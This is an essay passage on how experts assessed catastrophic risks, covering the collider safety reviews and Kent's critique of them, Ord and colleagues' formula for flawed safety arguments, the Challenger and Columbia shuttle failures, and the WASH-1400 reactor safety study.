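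*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats Castle Bravo as a warning about expert calculations in general. The bomb's designers understood the relevant nuclear theory and knew the stakes were high, but they applied the theory to an incomplete list of reactions.

A mistake of that size could have mattered in LA-602. If nitrogen had produced 2.3 times as much energy as the report assumed, the lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.7, and the reaction could in principle have sustained itself at that temperature. The air still would not have caught fire, because igniting it required about a hundred million times as much energy as the Trinity bomb released. No plausible error about nitrogen could have used up this second, much larger margin.

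### Strangelets and the cosmic-ray argument

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He mentioned another possibility, the strangelet, but called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Newspapers took up the story.

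Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and some physicists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. It could destroy the earth only if strange matter were the more stable form, the collider made a lump that survived, and the lump had a negative charge. A negatively charged lump would attract nuclei, convert them into strange matter and grow until it had consumed the planet, whereas a positively charged one would repel them.

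The main evidence against a collider destroying the world comes from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They have been striking the earth, the moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could turn ordinary matter into strange matter, they should have converted the moon long ago.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits a stationary moon flies on at great speed and may do nothing, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave their products almost at rest, with plenty of time to react. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, at the European laboratory CERN, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. The three physicists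 used the observed number of stellar explosions to calculate that the chance of disaster at RHIC was less than 2 in a billion per year.

The safety argument had a second gap, which nobody noticed until RHIC had been running for five years. Survivors of an extinction risk always find that no extinction has happened to them, so their survival doesn't by itself show that the risk is low. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom allowed for this by using estimates of when planets formed. If cosmic accidents destroyed planets often, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the earth formed rather late. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The corrected argument was more reassuring than the original, but Brookhaven had relied on the flawed one until then.

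### Who sat on the panels

Brookhaven's director responded to the publicity by asking four physicists for a report, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). They were Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that the scenarios were "firmly excluded by compelling arguments" and that there was no reason to delay. One of its better arguments was that if strangelets were a danger at all, older machines running at lower energies would have been more likely than RHIC to make them.

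None of the four was on Brookhaven's staff, but the director who wanted to start the machine had chosen them, and all came from the field it would serve. CERN's rivalry with Brookhaven gave the CERN group much less reason to find fault than it might seem. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, but CERN was planning its own collisions of heavy nuclei, and a finding that RHIC was dangerous would have cast doubt on CERN's machine too.

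A CERN study group declared the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, safe in 2003. A second group updated the work in 2008 as *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues. Four of the second group's five members belonged to CERN's theory division. Few people outside particle physics could have followed the calculations, which is a practical reason for choosing insiders. But an unwelcome answer would have hurt the insiders' employer, and later experiments on auditors suggest that who chooses and pays a reviewer affects what the reviewer reports.

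### Kent's criticism of the published bounds

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent criticised how the physicists who assessed RHIC had interpreted their own numbers. He quotes the CERN group's statement that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", a figure the group got by inverting its upper bound on the risk of disaster, 2 in a billion per year. At that rate, the chance of disaster over 500 million years is about 63%, so the group had called RHIC safe over a period in which its own bound allowed the earth's destruction to be more likely than not.

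An early version of the Brookhaven review contained a worse slip. It stated that the CERN bound, 2 in a billion per year, was a factor of 100 million below what safety required. Kent pointed out that this implied a 20% risk per year would be acceptable, or about 67% over five years. Nobody on the panel can have believed that. But four eminent physicists had made the claim in a document meant to reassure the public, which suggests that they had not thought much about what level of risk would be acceptable.

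Even when stated correctly, the bound was weak for stakes this high. With six billion people alive, a bound of 2 in a billion per year allows up to 12 expected deaths a year, or 120 over RHIC's planned ten years, and a laboratory expected to kill that many bystanders would not get permission to open.

In fairness to the panels, these figures were upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Observations of the moon and stars could not lower those limits further, but most of the physicists' confidence came from theory, which suggested that dangerous strangelets were extremely unlikely. Kent did not challenge the theoretical case. The companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, tests the robustness of the observational arguments and does not claim that the risk was too large. It also identifies a habit that may explain the slips. In everyday research,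 physicists sensibly ignore an idea that has a 1% chance of being right, but someone trying to exclude a global catastrophe should be alarmed by even a one-in-a-million chance of error.

### Black holes at the LHC

Under some theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could create microscopic black holes. The 2003 safety study relied on physicists' expectation that any such black hole would vanish at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s but nobody had observed. Two physicists had suggested in 2001 using colliders to test whether the radiation exists, and critics reasonably asked whether a safety case should assume the result of that test.

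In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also one of the five members of CERN's second group, answered with three arguments in sequence. Ord and colleagues lay them out:

1. Several different physical theories imply that the black holes would decay rapidly.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and the earth would have stopped them, so its survival shows that they are harmless.
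3. If they neither decayed nor kept their charge, they would either grow too slowly to consume the earth within its natural lifetime, or grow so fast that they would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to trap even fast-moving black holes, and astronomers observe many old ones.

This case is much stronger than the 2003 one, because the third argument relies on stars that anyone can observe and does not need Hawking to be right. Critics had challenged a real weakness, and the physicists did better work as a result. Neither Giddings and Mangano nor CERN's group published a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. A number that small can only be the probability of disaster assuming the physics is right, since the chance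 of a mistake in the physics must be far larger.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the probability that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability that it is flawed. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound, because no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed.

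Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

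One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also estimate that hospital staff get a drug dose wrong 1 to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. The CERN group's strangelet calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

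"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment into errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Hamming's visitor at Los Alamos had asked him to check only the calculations.

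Uncertainty can lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might also be wrong, and show that this changes little. Even with a 90% chance that the reported figure should stand, the remaining 10% chance of one in a million brings the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the published risk.

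### The number that nobody can measure

The weak point is P(X|not A), the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Retractions give some idea of how often arguments fail, but no record exists of how often the world ends when they do. In the example above, the answer depends almost entirely on this number:

| Assumed risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
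| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 2 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 1 billion |

A physicist who thinks that a flawed paper about strangelets makes strangelets no more likely will choose the bottom row, and the formula will change nothing. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to use. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about AI and the Challenger disaster, defends using such numbers in general, arguing that risk managers often have only rough and disputed expert judgements and cannot wait for better ones when they have to choose. That justifies using a guess, but gives no reason to prefer one in a thousand to one in a million.

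The chance of disaster if the physicists' safety argument is flawed is unknown, so it is better to ask how low it would have to be, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and someone should give an argument that it is.

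The physicists' best reply is to add independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. This makes it less likely that every argument fails, and if that is unlikely enough, the unknown chance of disaster in that case no longer matters. Three independent arguments that each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw would all fail together only once in a billion times, which would keep expected deaths within the limit of 1,000 even if failure meant certain disaster. But the same two people wrote all three arguments, and if there were a 1-in-10,000 chance of one mistake that undermined them all, the chance of disaster given that mistake would again have to be no more than 0.15%. Physicists who start from different evidence and check each other's work reduce the chance of a shared mistake far more than a fourth argument from the same two people would.

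Ord and colleagues argue that the formula gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can show with certainty that doing so will not destroy the world. No known mechanism connects pencils to catastrophe, so they consider keeping hold of the pencil just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. The possibilities do not cancel out for strangelets and black holes, because physicists had described a mechanism, however improbable, by which switching on the machine could cause a catastrophe that leaving it off could not.

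### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Ord and colleagues chose 1,000 expected deaths only as an illustration. Compton's reported threshold is equivalent to about 7,000, and the CERN group treated a risk equivalent to 12 a year as plainly safe, apparently without calculating that figure. None of these numbers came from a public decision. Kent complained that nobody involved in RHIC had seriously examined what risk would be acceptable. His criticism holds even if the true risk was zero, because the panels could not have known that when they recommended going ahead.

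Nuclear physicists are experts on how nitrogen or strange matter behaves, but they have no special knowledge of how many expected deaths a discovery is worth or how much weight to give people not yet born. Ord and colleagues therefore wanted a group from several disciplines to examine the LHC before it started. Both they and Kent proposed that one team make the case for safety while another tried to find flaws in it. Bethe had done something similar in Berkeley in 1942 when he attacked Teller's calculation, though that calculation made the case for danger.

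## The space shuttle: how warning signs came to be accepted

The physicists had to rely on calculation because they could not examine a partial ignition of the atmosphere. Engineers on the space shuttle had much better evidence. The shuttle's two booster rockets parachuted into the sea after each launch, and ships brought them back for engineers to take apart. From the second flight, in 1981, the engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, but NASA, the American space agency, kept flying the shuttle. On 28 January 1986 a joint in one booster leaked, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Seventeen years later another crew of seven died in Columbia because of a different fault, which NASA had also seen on earlier flights and accepted.

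### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters in steel segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each of these "field joints", the rim of the upper segment slid into a U-shaped groove on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, ran around the joint to hold in the burning gas, and putty shielded them from the heat. The official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, explains how the seal should have worked:

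1. At ignition, hot gas pushes on the putty, which compresses the air in front of it.
2. The compressed air forces the first ring into the gap between the metal parts and seals it.
3. This has to happen within a fraction of a second, because the same pressure bends the metal and widens the gap.
4. If the first ring fails, the second should take over, unless the metal has already moved away from it.

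Cold slows the second step because cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared this to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

The designers had expected pressure to close the gap, but a test in 1977 showed that pressure opened it. Thiokol thought this would cause no serious trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and drafted two further memos, which his branch chief signed. The Commission found no reply to either.

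In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had bent. It reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters waived the rule the following March, a week before the next launch. Several managers still assumed that the second ring would nearly always work.

### The damage, flight by flight

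| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA dealt with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a first ring by 1.3 mm | Top-level review for the next flight did not mention it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted "some" erosion on future flights |
| January 1985, joints at 53°F (12°C) | Soot had passed the first ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a second ring | Called the risk acceptable; the top-level review did not mention cold |
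| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 4.3 mm; the second had lost 0.8 mm | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| October 1985, joints at 75°F (24°C) | Soot had passed the first ring in two field joints | Top-level review for the next flight did not mention it |
| 12 January 1986, joints at 58°F (14°C) | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Challenger's readiness reviews did not mention O-rings |

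After the February 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by 2.3 mm at most. In the laboratory, a ring with 2.4 mm cut away still sealed. NASA treated the difference, about 5%, as a safety margin. The damage from April 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed, and blamed a leak test that had failed to detect a bad seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too.

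The leak test itself contributed to the ring damage. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, and at higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could later reach the first ring. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Both organisations knew about the holes. They kept the stronger test because a weaker one could pass a faulty ring if the putty was holding the air in. The choice was defensible, but it made damage so common that each new case was less alarming.

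The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, objected to officials' claim that the rings had a safety factor of three. They based this claim on erosion having gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman pointed out that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor. The designers had not meant the rings to erode, and nobody understood why they eroded on some flights and not on others.

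Some engineers were becoming frightened. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering that the same failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, but in October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, reported that it was being obstructed. His report began with the word "HELP!" Two months later Thiokol asked NASA to stop tracking the problem, which was still unfixed. The Commission's chairman asked Brian Russell, the engineer who had prepared the request, why he had done so. "Because I was asked to do it," he said. Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

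### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C) at the launch site in Florida. That evening Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference with NASA managers in Florida and Alabama that cold would slow the first ring's movement, and that by the time it moved the gap might be too wide for the second ring to seal. The Rogers Commission took testimony from most of the people who spoke on the call.

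The engineers had two main pieces of evidence. The most soot had got past the rings on the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, and Boisjoly had seen that it was jet black. In bench tests, the rubber had kept up with the moving metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, therefore recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

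NASA's managers found a weakness in this argument, since soot had also got through on the October 1985 flight, at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. He also objected that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that if Thiokol invented one on the eve of a launch, the shuttle might have to wait until April. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

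Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch. When NASA asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

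In a normal readiness review, the contractor had to show that its equipment was safe. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the reversal only days later. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that no such proof was possible. Five of Challenger's six field joints held even on the fatal flight, so a "proof" that cold joints fail would have been wrong about most of them.

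### What the temperature comparison left out

The engineers had a better case than they presented. When people on the call discussed temperature, they compared only the flights with damaged rings, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F in no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 of those at 63°F or colder.

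Higher leak-test pressure in the field joints could also explain the pattern, because NASA had raised it before all four cold flights. But the pattern holds among the 15 flights after that change, when field joints suffered damage on all 4 cold flights and 2 of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the six damaged ones. The sample is small, and no earlier flight had been anywhere near as cold as Challenger's last, when the joints were at about 30°F (−1°C). However, that lack of experience was a reason to wait.

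Everyone on the call had already seen the hazard, but nobody at Thiokol or NASA had estimated its size by comparing damage with temperature across all past flights. The data for that comparison already existed, although Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. Engineers at Marshall put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000, and the managers again put it at 1 in 100,000.

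The range safety officer had taken the outside view and counted failures among earlier rockets. He found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

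The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two. If every flight carried the same risk p, the chance of two or more losses was:

1 − (1 − p)^135 − 135 × p × (1 − p)^134

| Assumed risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
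| 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 13.5 | nearly 100% |

The record is therefore about 400,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers', but this does not show that 1 in 100 was exactly right. The test can reveal estimates that are too low but not ones that are too high, so the table also gives the expected number of losses. At a constant risk of 1 in 10, that number would be far higher than the number of shuttles NASA owned.

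The risk changed over time, though. In an analysis at the end of the programme, NASA put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights, well above even the engineers' estimate. At that rate, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss was about 8%. The successes that reassured managers would then have been largely luck. Engineers and managers were both insiders with access to the same hardware, so working for NASA did not in itself prevent people from seeing the danger.

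### Drift or gamble

Vaughan's explanation, in her 1996 book on the launch decision, is the normalisation of deviance. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of the book, notes that it looks beyond the familiar story of managers under pressure to meet a schedule. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers find something that the design did not predict.
2. They analyse it, conclude that the design can tolerate it, and allow the next flight.
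3. That flight returns safely, and the damage becomes part of the organisation's experience.
4. Similar damage later counts as expected, and somewhat worse damage needs only a small extension of what they have already accepted.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares this body of experience to an elastic waistband. Each decision can look reasonable to the people making it because they compare the latest damage with damage from the previous flight rather than with the original design.

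Structural secrecy explains why senior managers did not correct the drift. At a review within Marshall in February 1985, Mulloy presented an 18-page analysis that named cold as a factor. By the top-level review nine days later, somebody had cut it to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Marshall did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the anomaly reports sent to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. On the night before the launch, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but did not mention Thiokol's objections. He considered them settled at his own level. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch had he known about them.

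The rival view is that managers understood the danger and gambled. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's ideas to AI companies, calls this the "amoral calculator" model. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the official conclusion that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Some evidence supports the rival view. On a 1985 chart, Thiokol's response to the concern that the seal might fail was "accept risk". The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation in order to accommodate a major customer. While those managers were still deliberating, Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative in Florida, told NASA's managers that he would not want to justify the launch to a board of inquiry.

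Other evidence makes a deliberate gamble less likely. It would have meant risking seven lives, a shuttle and several careers to avoid a delay. The headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Witnesses had obvious reasons to say such things after the accident, so documents from before it deserve more weight. In January 1985 Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for an account of every past case of erosion, which someone hiding a known danger would be unlikely to do. The engineers had also come to accept the warning signs. Even Boisjoly was comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within past experience.

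Vaughan's account therefore fits the years from 1981 to 1985 very well, but the final night less well. NASA had justified earlier flights by saying that the damage was within its experience, whereas Thiokol's engineers were now saying that the temperature was outside it. By NASA's own reasoning, that should have counted against launching. Explaining why it did not also requires production pressure, which had reversed the burden of proof. Even so, the managers need not have gambled consciously, because their wish to satisfy a customer may have made the case for launching seem stronger than it was.

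### Columbia

The shuttle's fuel tank had foam insulation to prevent ice. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, because the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. The shuttles kept landing safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights.

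Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the front of the tank. Foam broke off this ramp on at least seven flights, and in October 2002 a piece hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier ramp loss they knew of this way. This time they assigned a lesser "action", due after the next launch, and then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. They were trying at the time to meet a February 2004 date for launching a section of the International Space Station.

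On 16 January 2003, foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. NASA engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, according to the board's account in Spaceflight Now, which also lists at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. The requests produced no pictures, and Furniss reported that the board's chairman told Congress bureaucracy had also prevented NASA from accepting another agency's offer to take some. Under NASA's procedures, the engineers studying the strike should have become a "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities, but a case study by NASA (2013) says they worked as an ad hoc group. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February. Pictures might not have saved the crew, although the board worked out a repair and rescue that might have succeeded.

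The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. NASA had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission recommended, but as budgets shrank, later managers undid them, giving contractors more work while cutting the staff who oversaw those contractors. NASA had also begun to separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones so that the unfamiliar ones would get more attention. This reform may have done harm, because foam was a familiar problem and so got less attention.

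Columbia is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory than it seems. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the board's conclusion does not independently confirm her ideas, although the downgraded classification and the postponed deadline are documented. There is also less evidence than with Challenger that managers knowingly gambled, because the board found no comparable series of increasingly worried memos about foam. Vaughan recounts that days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a large piece of foam and told reporters that it was probably not the cause and that "We were comfortable with it." He had an interest in saying so, but it was an odd thing to stress if he had privately feared the foam.

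The problem also persisted after Columbia. In a statement on SpaceRef, reviewers of the reforms that followed said NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 changes required before the next flight and missed chances to address the organisation's older habits.

### Were the signals clear at the time?

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that this comparison is possible only in hindsight. Someone playing Russian roulette knows that the gun may fire, whereas NASA's staff thought at each launch that they had the problem under control. Every mission produced many anomalies, and flights without damage followed flights with it. Investigators also start from the part that failed and work back through its records. They rarely look for equally alarming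 memos about parts that never failed.

Some of the warnings do not depend on hindsight. Ray objected to the joint more than eight years before the accident, and Boisjoly predicted a loss of life six months before it. Thiokol's first recommendation, if followed, would have stopped the launch, and the full temperature comparison could have been made with data from earlier flights. NASA was also able to act on warnings, and had grounded shuttles, sometimes for months, over faults it considered serious. This argument is much stronger for Challenger than for Columbia, where fewer people had raised the alarm.

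Feynman also checked whether he was seeing this pattern only because he had studied the part that failed. He examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The original rule limited an engine's flight time to half the time that two test engines had each run without failure. When cracks appeared in the blades of a fuel pump, NASA set the blades' limit at the shortest running time after which inspectors had found a crack. Officials then argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke.

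The standards had therefore slipped for a part that had caused no accident. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle, so NASA could not have predicted from slipping standards which part would fail or when. But even before either accident, the slipping standards gave managers good reason to doubt the figure of 1 in 100,000.

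## Nuclear power: forecast and actual rates of reactor accidents

Unlike NASA's managers, who had little analysis behind their figure of 1 in 100,000, American nuclear specialists spent three years in the early 1970s calculating how often a reactor would have a serious accident. Their forecast is one of the few insider forecasts of rare disasters that can be compared with a long record, because the world's power reactors have since run for more than 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year).

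They worried most about a core melt. After a reactor is shut down and the chain reaction stops, the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7% of the reactor's full-power output. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactivity. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked experts how likely one was. The experts put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

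### Event trees and fault trees

Probabilistic risk assessment replaces the poll with a calculation. It estimates how often an accident will happen from the failure rates of a system's parts, for which data exist. Analysts draw an event tree to show what could follow an initial fault, and fault trees to work out how each safety system could fail. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. A plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year.
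2. It can then cool the core with backup electricity or with a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam. The event tree branches at each system, depending on whether it works. The core melts only if both fail.
3. The fault tree for backup electricity has two routes to failure. Either both diesel generators fail, or the switchboard does. Each generator fails 1 time in 100, so both fail 1 time in 10,000. The switchboard also fails 1 time in 10,000. Analysts multiply probabilities when every part has to fail and add them when one failure is enough, which gives 2 in 10,000.
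4. The steam pump fails 1 time in 100. This sequence therefore melts the core 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 5 million years.
5. Analysts repeat this for every other sequence they can think of and add up the results.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that 1 grid failure in 1,000 comes from a flood that also disables the generators, the switchboard and the pump's controls. Such floods alone would melt the core 0.1 × 0.001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years, 500 times the first estimate. A third generator in the same basement would not help, because the flood would disable it too.

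### Rasmussen's estimate

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, was the first full assessment of this kind for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) commissioned it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the study when Congress made it responsible for the AEC's regulatory work. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people, of whom only about ten were AEC employees. But most of the work took place at the AEC's headquarters, and according to an NRC history, some AEC officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

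Rasmussen's team analysed two plants, one for each of the main American designs. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors, and expected most melts to kill nobody. The executive summary put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteorite. It put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

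The team worked hard to find single causes that could disable several systems or parts at once, such as a power failure or a maintenance error. They admitted that nobody could prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. The risk is 1 in 20,000 only if that judgement was right, so the formula for flawed safety arguments applies here too.

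### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and an important advance. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the group did not believe that Rasmussen's team had captured all the shared causes of failure. Other flaws biased the estimate upwards, such as giving operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that Rasmussen's findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

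A fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already shown that one event could disable several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. This happened partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart. Seven of the reactor's eleven relief valves failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours, leaving a small pump meant for another purpose as the only source of water. Staff repaired the valves in time.

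WASH-1400 had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. It added an analysis of the Browns Ferry fire that treated the failure of the last four valves as random and calculated a 63% probability that they would have failed sooner. The valves actually shared one supply of compressed air, which had run out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just run 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of running 500 miles on the next.

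The industry's research institute, EPRI, took a more favourable view of WASH-1400. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, but was probably too pessimistic. The NRC (1979) largely sided with Lewis. On 18 January it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

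### Three Mile Island

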